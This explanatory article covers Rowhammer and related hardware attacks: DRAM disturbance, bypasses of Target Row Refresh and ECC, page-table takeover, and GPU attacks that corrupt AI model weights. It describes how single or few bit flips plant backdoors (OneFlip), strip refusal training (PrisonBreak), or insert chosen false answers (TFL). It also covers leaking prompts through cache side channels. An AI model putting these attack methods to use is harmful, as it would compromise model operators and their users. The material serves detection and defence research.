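# Detecting Rowhammer and other hardware attacks on AI systems with performance counters

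## Computer memory and how Rowhammer corrupts it

Some attacks on computers exploit hardware behavior, so security software that inspects files and programs does not detect them. Rowhammer, the best known, corrupts data in memory that the attacking program has no permission to write. Other attacks read secrets through a side channel, an unintended signal such as the time a memory access takes. Processors contain performance counters, registers that count hardware events such as completed instructions and cache misses, and those counts may reveal an attack while it runs.

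How much a performance counter can reveal about an attack depends on what the attack must make the hardware do. A Rowhammer attack must make main memory open the same few rows of cells many thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second. Most of the discussion of detection below is based on this requirement.

### From the processor to a memory row

A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which have meaning only for that program. The processor translates each one into a physical address, the actual location in memory, using page tables that the operating system maintains. It also looks for the data in its caches, small and fast memories on the processor chip that hold recently used data. The doctoral thesis *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) describes Intel processors of its time, in which each core has two 32 KB level-1 caches, one for instructions and one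 for data, followed by a level-2 cache, and all cores share a level-3 cache, called the last-level cache. Data moves in lines of 64 bytes. If any cache holds the requested line, the request ends there. If none does, the request is a last-level cache miss and goes to the memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges commands and data with main memory.

Main memory consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores one bit as an electric charge on a capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. The cells form a grid whose rows typically hold 8 KB each, and the memory can open only whole rows. Many rows make up a bank. Banks work independently, so one can open a row while another is busy. Memory controllers take advantage of this by spreading neighbouring addresses across different banks.

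Every bank has a single row buffer, where all reads and writes happen. As Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM*, an activate command opens a row and copies its contents into the buffer, read and write commands work on the buffer, and a precharge command closes the row. If the next request is for the row that is already open, the controller serves it from the buffer, which is called a row hit. If the request is for another row in the same bank, called a row conflict, it takes longer because the controller must close the first row and activate the second. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, give a minimum of 46 nanoseconds between two activations in the same bank for current DDR5 (fifth-generation) memory.

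The charge in a cell leaks away, so the controller sends refresh commands at regular intervals to preserve the data. On each command, the memory recharges some of its rows, and every row is recharged once per refresh window, which lasts 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 and 32 milliseconds in DDR5. In DDR4, the window contains at least 8,192 refresh commands, one every 7.8 microseconds. This schedule leaves a wide margin under ordinary conditions. *REFault* (Gloor, Jattke and Razavi) cites earlier experiments in which cells at room temperature kept their charge for several seconds without a refresh. Rowhammer makes cells lose too much charge before their next refresh.

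### How repeated activation flips a bit

Rows lie so close together that each activation of one row, the aggressor row, drains a little charge from cells in the rows beside it, the victim rows. A single activation does no harm, because the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if enough activations fall between two refreshes of a victim row, the charge in its weakest cells drops too low for the memory to read them correctly, and their bits flip. The next refresh does not repair the error, because it writes back whatever value it reads from each cell. The attacking program never accesses the victim row, so it does not trigger the checks that normally keep one program out of another's memory.

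Only some cells can flip, and each can flip in only one direction. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is because hammering can make a charged cell lose its charge but does not charge an empty one. The charged state stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others, so whether a flip occurs depends on the data in the victim row. It also depends on the data in the rows above and below. The cells that can flip are in different places on each module, so an attacker usually has to search a particular machine for them first. This search matters to a defender because it is also done by hammering and lasts much longer than the flip that does the damage.

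Two pieces of hardware hinder a program from activating DRAM rows in rapid succession, and the first is the cache. When a program reads the same address repeatedly, only the first read reaches DRAM, and the cache serves the rest. The program must therefore remove the data from the caches after every access. Intel and AMD processors have an instruction that does this, and a program can also evict a cache line by accessing enough other data that competes for the same place in the cache. The 2017 thesis showed that the second method is fast enough to flip bits from JavaScript in a web page. With either method, each of these activations causes a last-level cache miss. Performance counters can count these misses, which is the main reason to expect them to be useful for detecting Rowhammer. However, Zhang and colleagues also list attacks that reach memory through a network card or through a graphics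 processor on the same chip, and this traffic may not appear among the cache misses of any program running on the processor's cores.

The row buffer is the other obstacle, because requests for a row that is already open are row hits and cause no new activation. An attacker therefore normally alternates between at least two rows of the same bank, so that each access closes the open row and activates another. In single-sided hammering, the two rows disturb separate neighbours. In double-sided hammering, they lie on either side of one victim row, and both cause it to lose charge. A third pattern, one-location hammering, needs only one row, but it works only if the memory controller automatically closes a row soon after each access.

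### How many activations a flip takes

The flip threshold is the smallest number of activations within one refresh window that flips a bit in a given chip. The limits in early counter-based detectors came from DDR3 measurements. Aweke and colleagues, who built one of those detectors, reported in 2016 that single-sided hammering needed 400,000 accesses to flip a bit, while double-sided hammering needed 220,000. The double-sided attack produced its first flip after 15 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the refresh window.

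Newer memory needs far fewer row activations to flip a bit because its smaller cells hold less charge and its rows are closer together. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 30 DDR4 server modules from Hynix. Gloor and colleagues obtained the first such figures for ordinary DDR5 desktop modules by building a circuit board that sits between the module and its slot and suppresses refresh commands.

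| Memory | Activations to the first flip | How the figure arises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 2014 | 140,000 | single-sided | Taneja and Qureshi |
| DDR3, most vulnerable modules | about 20,000 | lowest reported | Zhang and colleagues |
| DDR4, most vulnerable modules | about 10,000 | lowest reported | Zhang and colleagues |
| DDR4 server modules, 2017 to 2022 | 18,000 to 66,000 | averages for each type of module | Kamadan and colleagues |
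| DDR5, two devices | 16,000 | lowest over 128 tested rows | Gloor and colleagues |
| DDR5, other recent measurements | 5,000 to 12,000 | double-sided, for each aggressor row | Taneja and Qureshi |

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because some figures are minimums and others averages, and researchers differ in whether they count the activations of one aggressor row or of both. These differences are too small to explain the fall from 2014 to 2020 or the levelling off since then. Taneja and Qureshi put the lowest double-sided threshold of 2020 at 4,800 and report that the memory industry does not expect values below a few thousand. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) mentions, as speculation, a much lower threshold of around 500 for the latest DDR5 chips, but the measurements in the table do not support it.

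At 46 nanoseconds per activation, a DDR5 window of 32 milliseconds would have room for almost 700,000 activations in one bank, but refresh commands take up part of that time, and Taneja and Qureshi arrive at 620,000. A double-sided attack on a chip with a threshold of 4,800 needs 9,600 activations, which take about 0.44 milliseconds. A detector that reads its counters every few milliseconds would be too late to prevent that flip. This is the worst case, because it assumes that nothing in the memory reacts to the hammering.

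### Target Row Refresh and the attacks that get past it

The first response to Rowhammer was to refresh all rows more often, which limits the number of activations possible between refreshes but reduces performance. With DDR4, manufacturers introduced Target Row Refresh (TRR), a defence designed to detect aggressor rows and refresh their neighbours early. Kamadan and colleagues divide its operation into two phases. While programs run, the TRR logic monitors activate commands and records possible aggressor rows. When an ordinary refresh command arrives, it uses part of the refresh time to recharge the neighbours of a recorded row. TRR is usually in the memory chip, although some processors have a version in the memory controller.

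TRR's weak point is that a chip can track only a few of the tens of thousands of rows in a bank. Some designs keep a small table of counters, others pick activations at random and remember the row, and some combine the two. In all 30 of the server modules they examined, Kamadan and colleagues found a random sampler for each bank that could apparently hold one aggressor at a time. Manufacturers do not publish these designs, so researchers have had to infer them by observing which rows a chip refreshes early.

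Many-sided hammering exploits the small size of the tracker. It spreads activations over more than two rows in one bank, so the logic fails to track some aggressors or refreshes the wrong neighbours. The attack therefore needs more activations in total than double-sided hammering would on a chip without TRR. The first version, TRRespass, flipped bits on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. A later tool, Blacksmith, varied how often it opened each row and succeeded on all 40 DDR4 modules tested. Neither pattern is easy to recognise by looking for two very busy rows, because both use more rows and Blacksmith does not open its rows equally often.

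Half-Double, which Google's researchers described, exploits the fact that hammering can disturb rows beyond the immediate neighbours. Most of its activations go to a row two away from the victim. TRR responds by refreshing the row in between, but a refresh opens a row much as an access does, so the defence adds to the disturbance of the victim. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements in which hammering affected rows up to six away, so a defence that protects only adjacent rows does not cover every row at risk.

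Rowhammer disturbs memory by opening a row repeatedly, and RowPress does so by keeping a row open longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) treats both as forms of read disturbance. The two effects reinforce each other, and *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions to DRAM* (2024) notes that RowPress lowers the number of activations needed to flip a bit. This is a problem for every defence that counts activations, whether in the memory or in the processor, because a limit that is safe against Rowhammer alone may be too high for a row that stays open longer. Taneja and Qureshi consider the problem manageable if the memory controller closes rows promptly.

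DDR5 seemed for a while to solve the problem. ZenHammer, the first attack to flip bits on it, succeeded on only one of ten modules in 2024, as *TFL* (2026) recounts. A test by Gloor and colleagues indicates that this resistance came from DDR5's defences rather than from sturdier cells. With refresh commands suppressed, which also disabled TRR, their two DDR5 devices flipped bits at 16,000 activations, no better than DDR4. The sample is small, but the result fits Jattke's findings in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (2025). Jattke also found that none of the three Intel and AMD processors tested used refresh management, an optional DDR5 command that gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes.

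In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google announced an attack called Phoenix that got past the DDR5 defences. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reconstructed the TRR logic and found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, a pattern must stay synchronised with thousands of refresh commands. The attack flipped bits on all 15 SK Hynix modules tested and, as SecurityWeek reported, gained full control of a desktop machine in less than two minutes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, tripling the refresh rate makes the attack unlikely to succeed but lowers performance by 8.4% in a standard benchmark. The test covered only modules from SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer, so it does not show that every DDR5 module is vulnerable to the same attack.

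Phoenix also shows that an attack can take much longer than the earlier calculation suggests. A thousand DDR5 refresh intervals last 3.9 milliseconds, so a pattern that has to follow several thousand of them runs for at least tens of milliseconds, whereas a bit in an undefended chip could flip in less than half a millisecond. TRR does not stop a capable attacker, but it forces the attack to take longer and generate more memory activity, which makes it easier to detect.

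These failures have similar causes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes current TRR and error correction as probabilistic defences with too little randomness, which an analyst can bypass after learning how they work. The planned remedy is Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC), in which the memory chip counts the activations of every row, but systems in use did not yet support it when Google wrote in 2025. Microsoft instead built a defence called Sigries into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor. Sigries tracks busy rows precisely under normal traffic and switches to random sampling when its small tracker overflows. Taneja and Qureshi found a weakness in this switch and calculated that an attack could reduce the expected time to a failure to about one second, compared with 13 years for random sampling alone. The exact figure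 is uncertain because they had to infer the deployed design's settings, which Microsoft has not published.

Laboratory results probably overstate what an automated attack can do today to machines in everyday use. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a program that tried seven existing hammering tools, and collected results from 822 systems between December 2024 and June 2025. Bits flipped on 93 of them, or 11.3%. The first laboratory study, in 2014, found that 85% of modules were vulnerable. Much of the difference arises because the tools must identify which physical addresses lie in which bank, and this succeeded on only 45% of the systems. The program also lacked the ZenHammer tool for AMD processors. The 11.3% is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of how much hardware is susceptible, and Heckel and colleagues think better techniques could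 raise the share to between 20% and 40%.

### Error-correcting codes

Servers, including those that run AI models, usually have further protection from an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to correct or report a small number of flipped bits. On a typical DDR4 server module, each 64 bits of data have 8 check bits. The memory controller calculates these when it writes the data and uses them to check for errors when it reads the data back. *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, a 2019 paper on Rowhammer and ECC, explains that the data and check bits together form a code word, and that only certain combinations are valid. A flipped bit makes a valid word invalid, and the controller replaces the invalid word with the most similar valid one.

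How well error correction works depends on how many bits separate the valid words. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common type of code as correcting one flipped bit and detecting two. In such a code, any two valid words differ in at least four bits. One flip leaves a word one bit from the original and at least three from every other valid word, so the correction is safe. After two flips, the word may be two bits from the original and two from another valid word. The controller cannot determine which was right, so it should report an uncorrectable error, which stops the machine on many servers. Four flips in the right places produce another valid word, so the controller detects no error.

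Kamadan and colleagues worked out the code that Intel uses in two generations of server processors, Skylake and Cascade Lake. The code has the same minimum distance of four, but its designers also meant it to repair the failure of a whole memory chip, which requires correcting several bits at once. When two bits flip, the code often "corrects" the word to a wrong value, which looks like a successful repair to the rest of the system. With this knowledge and about 2.5 hours of preparation, the researchers changed data on a server in its default configuration, with ECC switched on, without crashing it. They used the flips to alter a public key in memory, and the server then accepted signatures that the owner of the original key had never made.

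ECC still helps against the attack. It corrects most single flips, and it makes the attacker's search slow and risky, since a wrong combination crashes the machine. It also leaves evidence, because the memory controller reports errors to the operating system. DDR5 chips contain a second error-correcting code, but it corrects errors inside the chip without reporting them. Its main purpose is to raise the yield of usable chips in production.

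### From one flipped bit to control of the machine

A random bit flip usually causes a crash or a wrong result. Serious attacks target data that the system's security depends on, and the classic target is the page table.

On the x86-64 processors common in PCs and servers, each page table fills one 4 KB page and has 512 entries of 8 bytes. An entry at the lowest level contains the number of a physical page, along with bits that record whether the program may write to it and whether ordinary programs may use it. Only the operating system can change these entries, and the isolation between programs depends on this restriction. If hammering flips one bit of the page number, the entry points to a different physical page. The distance between the two pages depends on the position of the bit. A flip in the lowest bit leads to the adjacent page, and a flip in the eleventh-lowest leads to a page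 1,024 pages, or 4 MB, away. The processor follows the altered entry like any other because it cannot check whether the operating system wrote it.

The program usually gains access to a page of no particular use, but the new page may contain one of the program's own page tables. The program can then write page table entries as if they were ordinary data and point them to any page in the machine, with any permissions, which lets it read and change all physical memory. For instance, it can give itself administrator rights by altering the operating system's record of which user it belongs to. One flip has been enough, though a page table had to lie on a suitable weak cell at the right moment, and arranging that takes up a large part of the attacker's preparation.

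Researchers have flipped bits not only in page tables but also in cryptographic keys, the parameters of neural networks, and program code, where a flip can disable a permission check. When several customers share one machine in a data centre, one customer can attack another.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the operating system can suppress or forge the output of any monitoring software on the machine. A local detector, including one that reads performance counters, therefore has to raise its alarm before the attack succeeds or send its evidence somewhere the attacker cannot reach. For the second case, they propose remote attestation, a protocol by which a machine proves its state to an outside verifier with signed evidence.

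### Prevention, detection and two kinds of error

TRR, faster refresh and ECC are forms of prevention, meant to keep bits from flipping or to repair them before any program reads the wrong value. Detection tries to recognise that an attack is under way or has taken place, so that a person or program can respond, for example by slowing down the suspicious program, refreshing the endangered rows or taking the machine out of service. The two overlap, since TRR contains a small detector, and a detector fast enough to trigger a refresh prevents the flip. Detection has a practical advantage for machines already in use, whose memory chips can't be redesigned, because nearly every modern processor has performance counters that software can read without any change to the hardware.

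A detector needs a rule for what counts as an attack. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as a number of cache misses per millisecond. A classifier learns its rule from labelled examples of attacks and normal programs. An anomaly detector learns only normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so in principle it can detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

Any such rule can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm during normal operation, and the false positive rate is the share of normal observations that the detector wrongly flags. A false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. Lowering a fixed limit catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No limit avoids both errors if some harmless programs use memory as heavily as some attacks do. This overlap becomes more likely as flip thresholds fall, because an attack on newer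 memory can succeed with fewer activations and so look more like ordinary work.

These definitions don't fully settle what counts as an attack. Heavy hammering may flip no bits, and a faulty chip or stray radiation can also flip a bit. Herrmann and colleagues cautiously treat any Rowhammer activity that flips bits as a sign of compromise, even if the flips occurred only during the attacker's search. This policy will sometimes isolate a machine that was not compromised. In their setting, that is less harmful than missing a compromised machine, which would keep exchanging data with all the others.

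## What hardware attacks can do to an AI system

Rowhammer threatens page tables, keys and program code on any computer. On a machine that runs an AI model, it also threatens the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learned during training and uses to compute every output. A flipped bit in a weight can change what the model does without crashing it. Since 2025, researchers have caused such flips in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run, and have gone on to take over the computer that contains the GPU.

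### Why model weights are a target

A server loads a model's weights once and leaves them in the same place in memory, perhaps for weeks, reading them for every request but never writing to them. Ordinary programs keep overwriting their data, which often erases a flipped bit, but a flipped bit in a weight stays until someone reloads the model. The weights also take up a lot of memory, 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. Software rarely detects a change, because almost every pattern of 16 bits is a valid number.

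The effect depends on which bit flips. The common 16-bit format FP16 has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and ten mantissa bits that form a whole number *m*. For ordinary values, with *e* from 1 to 30, the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Take a weight of 0.0390625, which equals 2^−5 × 1.25. Its exponent field holds 10 (01010 in binary) and its mantissa field holds 256.

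| Bit that flips | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.0390930 | less than 0.1% larger |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0546875 | 40% larger |
| Sign bit | −0.0390625 | same size, opposite sign |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.078125 | doubled |
| Highest exponent bit | 2,560 | 65,536 times larger |

A flip in the highest exponent bit adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16. The network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so one weight of 2,560 among weights of a few hundredths dominates the sum. The error then carries into every later layer.

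The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and nearly all trained weights lie in that range, so the damaging flip is from 0 to 1. Flips in GPU memory seem to favour this direction. *GDDRHammer* reports 379 flips in four banks of one card, of which 347 went from 0 to 1.

Many language models use BF16, another 16-bit format, with eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Its range is much wider, so the same flip would turn the example weight into about 1.3 × 10^37, and later calculations can easily overflow to infinity. Models compressed to 8-bit integers (INT8) are less exposed, because a flipped value still lies between −128 and 127. *TFL*, a 2026 paper on bit-flip attacks against language models, concludes that INT8 models usually take more flips to corrupt. The protection is incomplete because these models generally also store scale factors, often as floating-point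 numbers.

### Lost accuracy

The simplest attack makes a model useless. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) did this to five image classifiers with FP16 weights, using real bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. Attacker and victim took turns on the same card, ECC was off, and the victim used a memory manager that gives freed memory directly to the next program that requests it.

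Two of the four bit flips tested fell on the highest exponent bit of a weight. One of them cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other cut it to 0.02%. All five models ended at 0.12% or lower, about what random guessing achieves with a thousand categories. The other two flips fell in the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A similar attempt on 32-bit weights failed because none of the available flips fell on the highest exponent bit.

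These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which hit a different, randomly chosen weight, so the attacker did not need to know which weights mattered. For one of the damaging flips, the average loss exceeded 99% of the original accuracy after only eight attempts. The difficult conditions for plain sabotage are a shared card, a suitable weak cell and no error correction.

A few bit flips can badly damage even language models, which have far more weights than these classifiers. According to *TFL*, an attack called GenBFA needed only three flips to make a language model malfunction, and another called SBFA severely damaged the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B with one. Both attacks require access to the weights so that the attacker can choose the bits carefully. The damaged models tend to produce obvious nonsense, so users would soon notice.

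Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one bit flip cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek models in .gguf, a format that stores a whole model in one file. Selected flips in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, mostly led to harmful answers, while flips in the feed-forward layers more often damaged reasoning. Smaller models were more fragile.

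The arithmetic of 16-bit weights makes such effects plausible, but the explanation of how the flips occurred is much weaker. The abstract presents a remote attack over an ordinary network connection that flips a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds, yet the attack as described requires a program running on the victim's machine. The stated rate of 464.3 attacks per second is a bigger problem. If each attack is one row activation, only about 30 fit into a 64-millisecond refresh window, and flips take thousands. Rowhammer cannot explain the result unless each "attack" is a long burst of accesses.

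### Backdoors, missing safeguards and chosen wrong answers

An attacker may prefer a model that still appears to work. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack called OneFlip can put a backdoor into a neural network by flipping a single bit. Earlier attacks usually planted backdoors by tampering with the training data. OneFlip can target a model that somebody else has already trained properly, so an inspection of the training data would find nothing wrong.

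PrisonBreak, an attack by Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025), undoes a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. According to *TFL*, fewer than 25 bit flips were enough. Most other ways of getting round a refusal use a cleverly worded prompt, which a filter might recognise. PrisonBreak changes the model's weights, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists jailbreaking a language model among the Rowhammer exploits that researchers have already shown on GPUs, so the evidence for this threat does not come only from simulation.

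*TFL* targets particular questions. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and the method looks for weights whose change would make that answer more likely with little effect on anything else. In the paper's example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and still answers other questions correctly. The attack worked on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models with fewer than 50 bit flips, sometimes only a handful. The wrong answer would be hard to spot because the model's scores on general tests would barely fall.

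The attacker in *TFL* needs full access to the model's architecture and weights, but not to its training data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but getting this access to a company's private model is much harder. *TFL* also assumes that Rowhammer can produce each flip the attacker wants. On a real machine, the weak memory cells limit which bits can flip, so a count such as "fewer than 50 flips" measures how sensitive the model is but is little guide to how hard the attack would be on a given machine.

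Flips can also do harm outside the weights. A language model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in its key-value cache. Many servers share parts of this cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines flips in these shared parts, where one flip can affect every request that reuses the damaged block until the server discards it. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions of a BF16 number made the output collapse in fewer than 1% of cases. The exceptions were the three highest exponent bits. A checksum over the weights would miss this corruption, because the weights do not change.

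### From eight flips to control of the host

All of these attacks require flipping bits in the right memory, which for most large models is GPU memory. Until 2025 it was unclear whether Rowhammer worked there. A request to GPU memory takes about four times as long as one to CPU memory, which slows hammering, and the refresh window is at most 32 milliseconds. NVIDIA also does not publish how addresses map to rows and banks.

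GPUHammer showed that Rowhammer can flip bits in GPU memory, but it found only eight flips, in four banks of an A6000, after about 30 hours of testing per bank. The card uses GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. Its weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 activations, close to the figures for DDR4, and the attack bypassed a TRR-like defence in the memory. Eight flips on one card were not enough to establish whether the weakness was common or this card was unusually vulnerable.

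Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and flipped bits on 16 of the 17 A6000s, which belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but on none of the eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per GB, with a range of 233 to 4,051. The methods from GPUHammer, the first attack, produced an average of only 44 flips per GB on the same cards, so much of the memory's apparent resistance was due to the limitations of those methods.

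*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, showed that Rowhammer also works on the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on the workstation card.

The more important change in 2026 was that attackers used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which the GPU keeps in its own memory. A flip in a page table entry can give a program control over the GPU's address translation, much as on a CPU. The program can then read and write the data of everyone who uses the card. Each entry also records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host computer's, so a program that controls the entries can also reach the host's memory.

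Whether an attack on the GPU reaches the host depends first on the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of host memory a device can access. Without it, Hu and colleagues gained access to all of the host's memory in 63.2 seconds on average, and Wan and colleagues obtained root access, meaning unrestricted administrator rights. Many systems leave the IOMMU off. GPUBreach works even with it on, because the GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's data in host memory. Lin and colleagues corrupted data there that the driver trusts, which made the driver change other parts of the operating system's memory. This gave root access to a program that had started with no special rights.

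GPUBreach also makes the attacks on models described above easier. Once a program controls the GPU's page tables, it can change any weight with an ordinary write, including the 25 or 50 changes that an attack such as PrisonBreak or *TFL* requires. It no longer needs a weak cell under each weight. Lin and colleagues used the same access to read a language model's weights, which would give an attacker the knowledge these attacks require when the model is private. They also read secret keys from an encryption library.

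In another test, the researchers altered one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while it was in GPU memory, without changing the weights. The accuracy of image classifiers fell from up to 80% to 0%. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not have revealed the change.

### GPUThor and error correction on GPUs

All the attacks up to this point required ECC to be off. That is realistic for cards with GDDR6, where ECC is optional. In GPUHammer's tests, ECC slowed AI workloads by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning ECC on seemed enough to stop the attacks, because bit flips were so rare that two hardly ever fell close together.

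*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption by producing far more flips. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August. The table compares it with earlier attacks. The flip rates come from the *GPUThor* paper, except for GDDRHammer's, which is the average over 16 cards.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB | Error correction | Access shown |
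|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | off | another user's data on the GPU |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | A6000 | 1,032 | off | all host memory, IOMMU off |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 (A6000) | off | root, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | 45 | off | root, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | off on all four, also on for the A6000 | root, including with ECC on for the A6000 |

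The most vulnerable card was the A5000, where about one bit in 23,000 could flip. GPUHammer's rate on the A6000 was about one in 540 million. The lowest flip thresholds on the four cards were between 12,300 and 15,800 activations, in line with the earlier measurements, and the A5000's was the highest, so the cells themselves had not become weaker. A flip threshold describes the weakest cell researchers have found, so it is a poor guide to how many cells a stronger attack can flip.

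GPUThor's main benefit to an attacker is speed. Lin and colleagues needed almost 22 hours to get from the start of the search to root access on their A6000 with GPUHammer's method, but only about a minute on each of the four cards with GPUThor and ECC off.

ECC makes this much slower. NVIDIA's cards appear to protect each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 pairs of flips that such a code could detect but not correct, and two groups of three that it might silently turn into a different wrong value. They then turned ECC on, hammered four banks of the A6000, and recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

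Even an error that the card detects is useful to an attacker who only wants to cause disruption, because on these cards it stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error per hour. At that rate, the card would be out of service 22.7% of the time, assuming the recovery time of 0.3 hours measured in an earlier study of cloud GPUs. Each error also uses one of a bank's eight spare rows. The card reported itself as defective after the ninth error, within 18 hours.

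Lin and colleagues also obtained root access with ECC on, in two ways. The first used the silent corruption, which did not stop the program, so they could continue as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. The second used the uncorrectable errors, which were more common; 26 of the 94 were suitable. The card stops the attacking program about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error, which is long enough to use the corrupted page table entry. The second attack needs the IOMMU to be off, and it assumes that the attacker already knows where a certain data structure lies in the operating system's memory.

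The researchers showed root access with ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that does not let customers turn ECC on. The A6000 was also in a single-user machine, which makes memory layout easier to predict. Preparation took about four days, compared with less than a minute with ECC off, and they reported only one case of silent corruption. ECC therefore still stops most attempts and gives a defender days in which the card is correcting and counting errors. It also protects individual weights well, because a single bit flip in a weight has no effect when ECC is on.

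### What is known about data-centre GPUs

The largest models mostly run on data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use a different type of memory, High Bandwidth Memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30.

HBM is also vulnerable. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun and Osseiran (2023) used both Rowhammer and RowPress to flip bits in six chips of HBM2, an older version. Their laboratory boards gave them direct control over the memory commands, which a program on a GPU does not have. At least one of the chips contained an undocumented defence that tracked how often each row was opened. Susceptibility varied considerably between chips, and even between the layers of one stack.

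The failures on the A100 and A30 are therefore hard to interpret. The cells may need more activations, or the defence may have withstood the particular patterns the researchers tried. Lin and colleagues also suggest in *GPUHammer* that some bits on the A100 may have flipped unnoticed, because its memory corrects single flips inside the chip. The A6000 is another reason for caution, because the number of flips found on it rose from 16 per GB to more than 100,000 per GB in about a year without any change to the hardware.

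NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which makes it harder for one customer to crash the whole card, and can take the affected memory page out of use. Neither feature would help if the error correction wrongly treated three bit flips as one. Lin and colleagues expect that an attacker who managed to produce such flips could still gain root access.

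The risk also depends on how a provider divides a GPU among customers. The attacks on another user's data work only if both parties have data in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, available mainly on server GPUs, gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode reserves whole GPUs for one customer. According to Lin and colleagues, both arrangements prevent the kind of tampering they demonstrated. The arrangements are less certain to stop a customer from attacking the host computer by flipping bits in page tables, because that attack does not require a second customer on the GPU.

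### Learning a model or a prompt through side channels

Caches are the best-known source of side channels, which reveal data without changing it. When two programs share a cache, each affects how quickly the other gets its data. On one recent NVIDIA card, a request takes about 100 nanoseconds if the data is in the shared level-2 cache and about 300 if it has to come from memory. A program can repeatedly time its own requests to find out which parts of the cache another program has just used.

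A cache side-channel attack can reveal a neural network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Most of the network's computation is matrix multiplication, and the software library splits each matrix into blocks that fit into the cache. The number of blocks and the order in which the library processes them depend on the size of the matrix. *Cache Telepathy*, published in 2020, demonstrated the attack on CPUs. The attacker observed when the library called certain functions and used this to infer the matrix sizes, which narrowed the possible architectures of two well-known image classifiers from an enormous number to relatively few. The attacker had to run a program on the same processor and know which library the victim used. The attack did not recover the weights.

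Companies often keep the architecture of a commercial model secret, and knowing it makes other attacks easier. For users, the greater concern is that an attack could reveal their prompts. A language model starts by looking up a row of numbers for each token of the prompt in a large table. On a CPU, a program that could tell which rows had just entered the cache would learn something about the words in the prompt. The program would need to take fine measurements at the right moments, and other activity on the machine adds noise.

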